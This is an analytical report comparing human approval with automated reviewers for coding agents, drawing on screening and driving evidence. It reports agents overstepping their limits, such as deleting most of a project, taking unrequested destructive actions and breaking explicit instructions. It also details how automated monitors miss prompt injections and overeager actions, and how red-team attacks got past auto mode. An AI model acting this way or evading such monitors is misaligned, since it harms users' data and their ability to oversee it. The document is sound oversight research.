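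The AI workflow found 15% more cancers, 7.3 per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, and reduced radiologists' workload by 64%. The recall rate also rose by 15%, more than the trial's limit allowed. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the recall rates as 4.8% and 5.5%, which works out at about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer. The extra recalls all came from examinations that two radiologists read with AI support, and none came from the women whom the AI cleared, so the automated part of the workflow did not cause the increase.

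Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, compared AI with and without a radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. A radiologist therefore seems to add a little to AI here, whereas in the written diagnosis trials doctors with AI did worse than AI alone.

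An autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease has passed a trial designed for US regulators. Sánchez reports that it caught 87.2% of cases among 900 people with diabetes and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without the eye disease, with no specialist checking its results. The task was narrow, and a positive result could lead to a specialist's examination.

Long use of AI may also weaken the skills of the people who are supposed to check it, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators. In a randomised trial of colonoscopy, AI that highlighted possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found precancerous ones from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in another study that Sánchez reviews, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used it routinely. That study compared periods before and after AI was introduced, so something else may have caused the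 drop.

### Supervised cars and driverless cars

A car with driver assistance can steer, accelerate and brake while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and takes over if necessary. A driverless car has nobody in that seat. Neither needs a person's approval before it acts.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). This compares AI alone with a person alone, so it doesn't show whether human supervision would make Waymo's cars crash more or less.

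Tesla's figures for supervised driving look even more favourable. Its *Vehicle Safety Report* for the third quarter of 2025 gave one crash per 6.36 million miles in Teslas using Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it. But people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles Under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and driver age, and most of the apparent advantage disappeared.

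The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, studied Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation and in 2024 reported little evidence that such systems prevent crashes. By contrast, the institute estimates that automatic emergency braking with a collision warning halves the rate at which cars rear-end others. With emergency braking, the person drives while the machine does the checking, which demands constant vigilance.

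US regulators have also documented failures of supervision. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration completed an investigation of 956 Tesla crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the car hit another vehicle or an obstacle in its path although an attentive driver would have had time to respond. Drivers missed these hazards, but nobody counted the ones drivers caught, so we can't calculate a catch rate from the investigation. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers.

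### Why the crash rates are hard to compare

Comparing Waymo's 82% with Tesla's figures can't show which arrangement is safer, because too much else differs. Waymo has done most of its driving on city streets within areas it has mapped and tested. Its cars are newer than the average car on the road, carry more sensors than a Tesla and receive regular maintenance from the company. Any of these differences could reduce crashes whether or not a person was supervising.

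Waymo's comparison with human drivers is more careful than Tesla's. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used human crash rates from the same cities and adjusted them for where Waymo's cars drove. They also raised the human rate for injury crashes to account for crashes not reported to the police. This increase is reasonable, but the size of Waymo's advantage depends partly on it.

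Reporting rules differ too. US regulators require driverless operators to report even fairly minor crashes, whereas makers of driver-assistance systems must report only the more serious ones, and only if the system was in use shortly before impact. An operator also learns of nearly every crash in its own fleet, while a carmaker may never hear about some of its customers' crashes. Comparing raw counts would therefore make driverless cars look worse.

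Waymo's remote staff answer questions when a driverless car meets a confusing situation, although the car continues to do the driving. Waymo's record therefore corresponds to that of an autonomous agent that can ask a person for help. In supervised cars, drivers prevent some crashes by taking over, which improves the system's published record. Neither set of figures shows how the software would perform without human help.

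Waymo and Tesla both publish their own safety results and have a commercial interest in them. Waymo publishes detailed crash data, so outsiders can check its calculations, while Tesla publishes mainly totals. Even Waymo's 270 million miles are too few to establish whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. The US averages roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so only about three deaths would be expected over that distance with human drivers.

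Counts of injury crashes also miss some kinds of failure. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A person in the driver's seat would probably have understood what the patrol cars were doing. City rides continued, at more than half a million a week.

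By 30 November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A software fault can affect every car in a fleet at once, unlike one driver's lapse. But a company can halt its whole fleet or repair the fault in every car, which no one can do with millions of inattentive drivers.

### What carries over to software agents

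The clearest lesson from screening is to focus human review where the risk is highest. An agent could take low-risk actions without approval and send the riskiest to one person, or even two. But MASAI's risk score was applied to a steady stream of similar images, and cancer registries could reveal what screening had missed. Agents constantly encounter new tools and kinds of task, and few companies have any equivalent of a cancer registry. Agents also face attackers. Someone who plants a prompt injection has every reason to make a dangerous action look routine, whereas no one alters a mammogram to lower its risk score.

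An approval prompt can't copy MASAI's hidden marks exactly, because the user has nothing to judge until the agent proposes something. But users could list the systems the agent must leave alone before a task begins, then check each request against that list. This would let them judge requests without starting from the agent's account.

Evidence from medicine and driving is less useful on authorisation, because the goal is already known. Every woman who attends screening wants doctors to find any cancer, and a taxi passenger has chosen a destination. But only an agent's user knows what they meant by "old branches". That knowledge is like the clinical history that made the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment more accurate. The case for asking a person is strongest when they have such knowledge, and weaker when they see only what the AI has already seen.

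Radiologists can also flag a doubtful image with limited harm, because a recalled woman has further tests before any treatment. An agent's user may have no such later check, since approving a deletion may be the last step before the data disappears. The screening results therefore apply best to agents whose actions someone can reverse, or inspect before they take effect.

Supervised driving is a better guide to watching an autonomous agent than to answering approval prompts, because a driver may have only a second or two to react, while a prompt stays open until someone answers it.

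Waymo's record shows that driving without a supervising person can result in fewer injuries than ordinary human driving. However, its cars work in restricted areas with remote help available, and their crash rate can be compared with a well-measured human one. A coding agent in a tightly limited sandbox has some of the same protection, but one with access to a company's whole network does not. Coding agents are also harder to compare with people, because no one has reliable figures for how often programmers make mistakes such as deleting the wrong branch.

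## Usage records from deployed coding agents

Companies that make coding agents can see how people answer approval prompts on their own projects, where a mistake has consequences for them. These records cover far more decisions than any experiment. However, they usually don't include which requests were dangerous, so evaluators can measure how often people refuse requests but can't tell how often they should have refused.

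### Commands approved, plans rejected

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97%. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer unwanted commands, or newer users may have had different habits. Because most requests are safe, approval rates can't show which of these explains the increase.

Figures from OpenAI give a rough idea of how many requests should be refused. Trębacz and colleagues describe an illustrative set of 10,000 actions by Codex at the company, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval. The automated reviewer refused 7, or about 1%. It may have missed some dangerous requests, and Claude Code's requests may differ from Codex's. Still, if dangerous requests are about this rare, many of the 3% that Claude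 Code users refuse are probably harmless commands they didn't want.

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval, and users rejected 39% of those plans, so the 97% acceptance rate can't mean that they accept everything the agent proposes. Anthropic interprets the gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than commands, but the two rates would differ even if people read both equally closely. A plan makes many choices at once about what the user wants, so it is more likely to need changing. A user who dislikes one step may also reject the whole plan to get a revised version, which wastes little because no work has started.

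Plans also concern decisions that users tend to make themselves. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The 39% therefore shows people exercising authorisation, but it is little evidence of whether they would notice an error in a command that carries out an approved plan.

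### Which requests people say they read

Users may be saving their attention for the permission requests that matter. *Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). But 76.6% said they looked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges. 61.7% also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it administrator rights.

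Someone who clicks through 95 requests to run tests but studies the five that delete or send something might still catch most dangers, despite a high approval rate. But this selective reading depends on recognising a risky request at a glance, and Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. People may believe they slow down for risky requests more often than they do. Time pressure also interferes, and one interviewee described reading nothing when a delivery was due in three hours.

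*From Delegation to Action Approval* also found that developers reviewed some types of action more closely than others. Of the 203 developers surveyed, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. But developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types.

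### Turning the prompts off

Many users avoid permission prompts. They can write a rule that allows certain commands in advance, click "don't ask again" on a prompt, or start a session in a mode that bypasses permissions. Anthropic's August account gives figures on the use of all three with shell commands, the typed instructions that an agent can use to control much of a computer.

| What Claude Code users did | Share |
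|---|---|
| Wrote a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Allowed every shell command | 5% |
| Allowed any program in a language such as Python | Another 43% |
| Had ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Started the session in bypass mode | 25% of interactive sessions |

Anthropic treats a rule that allows Python as essentially equivalent to one that allows everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active command-line users, as they appear to be, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

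The 62% includes people who bypassed a prompt only once, so the 25% better indicates how much work proceeds without approval. Some of those sessions may have run on isolated machines, where Anthropic considers bypass mode acceptable. But if a quarter of dangerous actions occur in sessions without prompts, users who catch 80% of the rest catch only 60% overall. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people see, so it leaves out these sessions. It also leaves out the later commands, possibly hundreds, that a user approves by clicking "don't ask again" once.

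Trębacz and colleagues saw the same behaviour among Codex users. Some switched to Full Access, which removes the sandbox's restrictions. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a "sizable minority" had allowed every command that begins with the word "python". One settings file gave Codex standing permission to launch another copy of itself with the checks turned off. Frustration is a more plausible explanation than ignorance of the technology, since these people worked at OpenAI and Codex had to stop and ask permission even for mundane network requests and simple scripts.

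Evidence from outside the two companies supports the same conclusion. UpGuard's *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026) drew on more than 18,000 settings files that developers had made public on GitHub. One in five of these developers had let agents take high-risk actions without human oversight. People who publish their settings may not be typical, and UpGuard is a security company with an interest in such findings. Anthropic and OpenAI also had a reason to publicise the problem, because both were introducing automated reviewers to address it.

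### How user review contributed to lost files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of them, someone had suffered confirmed harm. The rest demonstrated an attack or described a weakness.

User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports (36%). In 80 of these, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, typically because the user had enabled a mode that allows every action. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the effect of the command. Some involved both. The model contributed to 168 reports, and the software that runs its commands and enforces restrictions contributed to 218.

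Most failures of user review therefore involved a missing check, not a user who studied a clear prompt and misjudged it. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Prompts can also encourage users to give up the check. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, the prompt showed a dense chain of commands and an option to stop being asked about one of them, an editing command that can also alter other files.

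These counts can't show how much protection prompts provide, because people post about disasters but rarely about deletions they refused. A prompt would not necessarily have prevented the 80 cases that involved automatic approval either, since the user might have said yes. The study is more informative about what happens after an error. Among the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks where the researchers could tell, 83% of users noticed immediately, but 40% of cases involved data that nobody could fully recover. Close supervision after the action had run would not have helped in those cases.

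### Do experienced users supervise better?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives a more favourable explanation of why people stop approving individual actions. It used records of Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

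Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concluded that experienced users shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

Anthropic's study of expertise provides some support for this. A model rated how well each user understood the task. Among sessions that ran into errors or other trouble, 15% of those with expert users ended in success that the researchers could verify, compared with 4% of those with novices, after adjusting for the kind and value of the work, among other things. Experts also abandoned far fewer troubled sessions. People who understand a task therefore seem better at noticing that an agent has gone wrong and correcting it. But this study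 measured whether people got the result they wanted, and an agent can deliver that result while deleting something else.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks, because interruptions could rise even if people stopped fewer actions in total. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a request, but with automatic approval, interrupting is the main way to stop it. Anthropic also acknowledged that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the product's default settings steer new users towards approving each step. People who found the agent unhelpful may have left before reaching 750 sessions, which would skew the experienced group towards those who found it helpful.

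Turns also vary in length. In the expertise study, a novice's prompt typically led to about 5 actions and an expert's to about 12. If new and experienced users differ by the same amount, new users interrupt 1 time per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. This calculation is rough, because long experience with Claude Code is not the same as expertise at a task, but it shows that people could interrupt more turns while checking a smaller share of the agent's actions.

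People's reasons for interrupting matter more than how often they interrupt. Anthropic had Claude group the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In the largest group (32%), users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). The published list is not exhaustive, but none of its main categories is specifically about preventing harm. Developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* also intervened more often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

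That survey also directly tested whether developers who give agents more autonomy compensate in other ways, and they didn't seem to. They tended to approve actions with less scrutiny when the agent did ask, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. These are self-reports from a single point in time, so they don't show how the same person's behavior changes with experience, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that experienced users supervise more closely.

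Independent records are also mixed. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, with little change over time. The technology news site The Decoder had likewise read Anthropic's own figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. But the users in *SWE-chat* also objected to the agent's work or corrected it after about 46% of prompts, so they were clearly not passive, although as early adopters they may have been more engaged than most.

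Active users can still miss security problems. Baumann and colleagues found that people objected about equally often whether they or the agent wrote the code that went into the project. But an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly all of the code, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. The kinds of project may have differed, and a scanner can raise false alarms. Even so, how often people object appears to be a poor measure of how many security flaws they catch.

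*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something a coding agent had done. The episodes come from 20,574 sessions, some of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat. The most common complaint was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction (38%). About 90% of episodes took up the developer's effort or reduced their trust but caused no irreversible damage. The study deliberately excluded problems that developers missed or fixed without comment, so it can't show what share of problems they catch. The results suggest that correcting an agent is mostly ordinary project management, though the agent occasionally does something dangerous.

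Experienced users therefore stay involved, and probably get better results. It is not known whether they stop a larger share of dangerous actions. They may also have little time to interrupt, because the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and a deletion within it could take less than a second. Anthropic concludes that people should be able to intervene when it matters. This is sensible for long, reversible work, but the ability to intervene gives little protection against a single irreversible command.

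### Harm in manually and automatically approved sessions

One comparison measures harm itself. Anthropic took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to having their data used. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. It also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an unrequested action with a severity of at least 7, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

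These records are useful because they come from real projects, and they agree with the direction of Anthropic's approval experiment. But users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. People working on production systems may choose manual approval because their work is dangerous, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes production changes. If users follow that advice, the manual group would include more of the sessions that could cause severe harm, which would make manual approval look worse even if it prevented some of the damage.

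The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety system flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 automatic ones. Anthropic's rates would then mean 63 manual sessions with serious harm and 72 automatic ones, reversing the ranking. Without the real counts, a lower rate among flagged sessions doesn't establish a lower rate overall. The sample may also be unrepresentative because it includes only accounts that opted in to sharing their data, and organisations with sensitive systems may be less willing to do so.

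The model that graded the sessions could also have introduced errors. If it resembled the automated reviewer, it might have repeated the reviewer's mistakes and judged harmful actions harmless, hiding some of the harm in the automatic group. The grader also had to decide what users had explicitly asked for. If it relied only on their written instructions, it might have counted an action as unrequested even though the user had knowingly approved it at a prompt.

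A person may not have seen each harmful command under "manual approval," either. Broad permission rules, such as those that allow any Python program, remain active in manual mode, but automatic review sets them aside. Part of the gap could therefore come from commands that no one reviewed. The comparison is fair for a company choosing a default setting, because real users write such rules, but it is a poor test of what a person who reads every request would catch.

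Anthropic's change of default on 14 August made a better comparison possible. Among accounts that had never chosen a mode, the company could measure serious harm across all sessions before and after that date. Enterprise accounts, which didn't switch that day, could help show whether other changes, such as a new model, caused any difference.

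## Automated reviewers in place of the approving person

Before 2026, Claude Code users who were tired of permission prompts could either confine the agent to a sandbox, which needed more setup each time the agent had to do something new, or turn the checks off. Auto mode, which uses an automated reviewer, is a third option. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026.

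Whether switching to an automated reviewer makes someone safer depends partly on what they did before. It adds review for a person who had turned off every check, but it replaces human review for a person who read each request carefully.

### How auto mode decides

Suppose Claude Code is about to delete the old branches on a team's shared server. It has already listed them, and a separate program scanned that list before the agent read it. The program also scans files and web pages before the agent reads them. If the text looks like a prompt injection, the program adds a warning but lets the agent continue.

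Claude Code then checks the deletion against the user's own rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. If no rule applies, the agent can read files and make most edits inside the project folder without review, because users can inspect and undo those edits with version control. Nearly everything else, including this deletion, goes to the reviewer.

The reviewer first runs a fast yes-or-no filter, without reasoning, that is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter blocks an action, the same model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. Here it should block the deletion, because the request was vague and the deletion is irreversible. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue, such as deleting only the branches on the user's machine. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the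 user for approval.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. This prevents the explanations from swaying the reviewer toward a bad decision and keeps out most planted instructions. Anthropic also found that including the explanations and output made the reviewer miss more overeager actions. Giving it only the commands led to the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

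The drawback is that the reviewer can't always tell what a command will affect. If the agent cancels job "abc123", the job owner's name may appear only in output that the reviewer never sees. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some of these facts separately, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the reviewer should block any attempt to send code to the server, even though its default rules allow this. The reviewer finds these limits by rereading the conversation at each check, so a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a permanent rule for anything that must never happen.

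### How Codex Auto-review differs

With OpenAI's Auto-review, when Codex asks to go beyond its sandbox, for instance to reach the network or edit a file in another folder, a second Codex agent reviews the request instead of the user. OpenAI says that Auto-review only changes the reviewer and does not itself grant Codex any permissions.

Auto-review therefore never checks what Codex does inside the sandbox, which can include deleting files in the user's project. Auto mode reviews most commands wherever they act, though it also lets ordinary file edits through. When Auto-review does check a request, it has more information than Claude Code's reviewer because it can read command output and the agent's visible messages. It can also look things up, but rarely does.

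In the snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review answered the 720 requests to go beyond the sandbox and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user had to answer 3 questions instead of 720.

The snapshot shows how much work Auto-review saves, but it doesn't measure whether Auto-review stops dangerous actions. In a separate sample, Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved themselves. At that rate, it would refuse six or seven of 720 such requests, so users might have allowed all seven of the actions it actually refused. Some of those actions might still have been unwise, because people approve requests so readily.

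### What the companies measured

| Reviewer | Test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Ordinary actions at Anthropic | 10,000 | 0.4% refused |
| Auto mode | Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% missed |
| Auto mode | Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | Not stated | 90.3% caught |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | Not stated | 99.3% caught |

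Anthropic published the auto mode results in March 2026, and OpenAI published the others in April. The 17% miss rate is the most realistic, because it comes from real actions the agent attempted while trying to help someone. It is also the least precise, because nine misses in 52 are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it refused 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut those refusals to about 0.4% but let more overeager actions through. The reviewer became less ready to refuse, but reasoning also helped it tell overeager actions from ordinary ones. Combining the rates from the two sets of actions gives a d′, a measure of that ability, of roughly 2.9 for the filter alone and 3.6 for both stages.

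Even with a false denial rate of 0.4%, most refusals may be mistaken. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 10,000 actions auto mode would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and refuse 40 safe ones. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a refusal, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But at a 0.4% false denial rate, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of including a refusal.

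Auto-review's 99.3% catch rate covers three kinds of injection attack: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the rate fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the extra misses weren't serious and researchers often agreed with the reviewer's decision.

### Why the miss rates don't line up

Auto mode missed 17% of the real overeager actions in March and 11% of the commands that Anthropic planted in its August experiment with human testers. The lower August figure doesn't show that auto mode improved in between, although Anthropic changed both the model and its rules.

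The two tests pose different problems. A reviewer could refuse a planted command because it was unrelated to the task, but an overeager action is related to the task. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrites the shared history of those changes. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined depended on whether such a remark counted as consent, a question that blatant commands rarely raise.

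The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. So the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the reviewer may miss more of those. The same selection would inflate people's catch rate if they were tested on this set, because some of the actions were included only because a person caught them. The testers' catch rate of 13.6% therefore can't be compared with auto mode's 83% on the overeager actions.

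### Two outside tests involving Anthropic

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, in a pilot project with Anthropic. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the automated reviewer more information about its surroundings. The reviewer's miss rate across all the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%.

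Part of that fall could reflect tuning to the attacks Apollo had shared, so Apollo withheld a second set from Anthropic. On this set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The improvement therefore seems to extend to new attacks. But Anthropic did not publish the number of attacks or whether the stricter reviewer refused more safe actions. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no rates and describes the pilot as a way to develop the method. Apollo also makes its own monitoring product.

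Anthropic commissioned the other test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each.

| Agent | Without a reviewer | With its automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0.09% of attacks succeeded, on average | 0 of 720 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% (42 of 720) |

The zero is weak evidence about auto mode, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. The drop for Codex is much larger, but it isn't due only to the reviewer, because the unreviewed version ran in Full Access mode, which also removes the sandbox.

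Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are likely to end alike. Zero successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, whereas 720 independent attempts would probably put it below about 0.4%. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to auto mode itself. The test also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

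Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode with Claude Opus 5, one of the models in the test. It worked in three or four of five runs, depending on the version. Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that these samples are small. Willison agreed with Rehberger that anyone who might attract an attacker should run agents in a sandbox, and later accepted that the attack wasn't a prompt injection in the usual sense. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the test's result of zero, but it shows that a test of one kind of attack can miss others.

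### When the user hasn't stated the limits

Reviewers do far worse when a request leaves its limits unclear. Ji and colleagues tested auto mode in April on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches. It missed 81% of the unauthorised actions. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits in the project folder, which auto mode doesn't review. The reviewer checked the other 160, missing 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and refusing 31.9% of the authorised ones. Those refusals may not all be errors, since *SteerBench-Work* (2026) argues that holding back can be right when the authorisation is ambiguous.

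Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the tasks in November with newer versions of three products. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions, Codex's missed 78 of 84, and the reviewer in Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, missed 28 of 35. These figures don't rank the three, because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions. Claude Code's reviewer was also inconsistent, missing 10 and then 16 of the same 24 actions when the researchers submitted them twice more.

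The cause was mostly missing information. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, and the benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, a limit the user had never mentioned. Of the 143 unauthorised actions in the study, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A reviewer could only have guessed at these rules or asked about them.

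Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request and submitted the same actions again. The sentence could, for example, name the owner and the component whose files the agent could delete.

| Reviewer | Unauthorised actions missed, before and after | Authorised actions refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

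Both kinds of error fell, which could not have happened if the reviewer had only become stricter or more lenient. A stronger model did not reliably help. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of the 84 actions with its usual model and 82 with a more capable one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 with a stronger model, but only because that model declined to give a second judgement and Claude Code treats a missing judgement as a refusal. With the stronger model, Claude Code also refused far more harmless actions.

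The added sentence helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an unauthorised action. The sentence therefore lowered residual risk by reducing both the number of dangerous attempts and the share that got through.

Some errors remained even when the limits were stated. In one run, OpenAI's Codex reviewer rated 76 of the 84 actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of those 76, nearly always because the damage seemed small or reversible. The reviewer weighs risk against authorisation, so it can approve an action despite a clear limit.

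These results come from tasks designed to be ambiguous, and the added sentences came from the answer key. Real users would have to think of the right limits themselves, and nobody tested partial or mistaken ones. But only the user can supply these limits, and asking for a few before work begins may be a better use of the user's attention than asking them to approve each command.

### Judging a command by its effects

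Clear limits don't help if the reviewer can't see what a command does. The same rebuild command may delete only temporary files in one project but the source code in another, depending on a file the command uses.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a reviewer built to deal with this. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's working environment, records which files changed and which connections the command attempted, and gives an AI model a short report. If the model approves, the changes stay. If the model refuses, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

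The researchers tested it on 682 tasks with various dangers and on 102 in which a tool the user asked for secretly damaged files.

| Reviewer | Harm in the 682 tasks | Harm in the 102 hidden-danger tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper in Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% |

Auto mode was only modestly better than no reviewer here. However, the researchers replaced both Claude models, using a Chinese model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the reviewer. They also did the runs without a reviewer outside Claude Code. The result therefore tests auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic sells. The researchers also had an interest in their own system doing well. They left out Codex because most of the harm would have occurred inside its sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

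The most convincing comparison tested Caper's own model with and without the report. Each hidden-danger task had a harmless twin with an identical request and command. The model blocked a command the task needed in 61.8% of the harmless twins without the report and in 1.0% with it. Harm in the dangerous tasks also fell with the report, from 17.6% to 7.8%. The model's median decision took about three seconds with or without the report, and the trial run added about 0.5 seconds for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one.

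Caper can't undo an email or a payment, so it disconnects the command from the network during the trial run. This works for cleaning up files, but is less useful for an agent whose job is to change other people's systems.

### What is left for the person

Both products involve the person mainly after the reviewer has refused an action. The person can then allow a safe action that the reviewer blocked by mistake, but can't catch a dangerous one that the reviewer approved, because nobody asks them about it.

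According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated refusals usually mean that the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems. Many of these prompts therefore probably concern safe actions, but some could come from an agent that keeps trying to do something it shouldn't. A person who sees three such prompts a day has more time to tell these cases apart than one who sees hundreds. But in auto mode, carelessly approving a single prompt both runs the action and resumes automated review.

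Codex interrupts its work after the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or ten of the last 50 it reviewed. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the request goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse it again. This protects against some careless approvals, but it can frustrate a user who was right to approve the action.

Many agents run with nobody available to approve their actions. In March, Anthropic said Claude Code would end such a run after the reviewer repeatedly blocked actions. Its later documentation says the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. An agent that meets the same obstacle all night may make many attempts, and each gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake.

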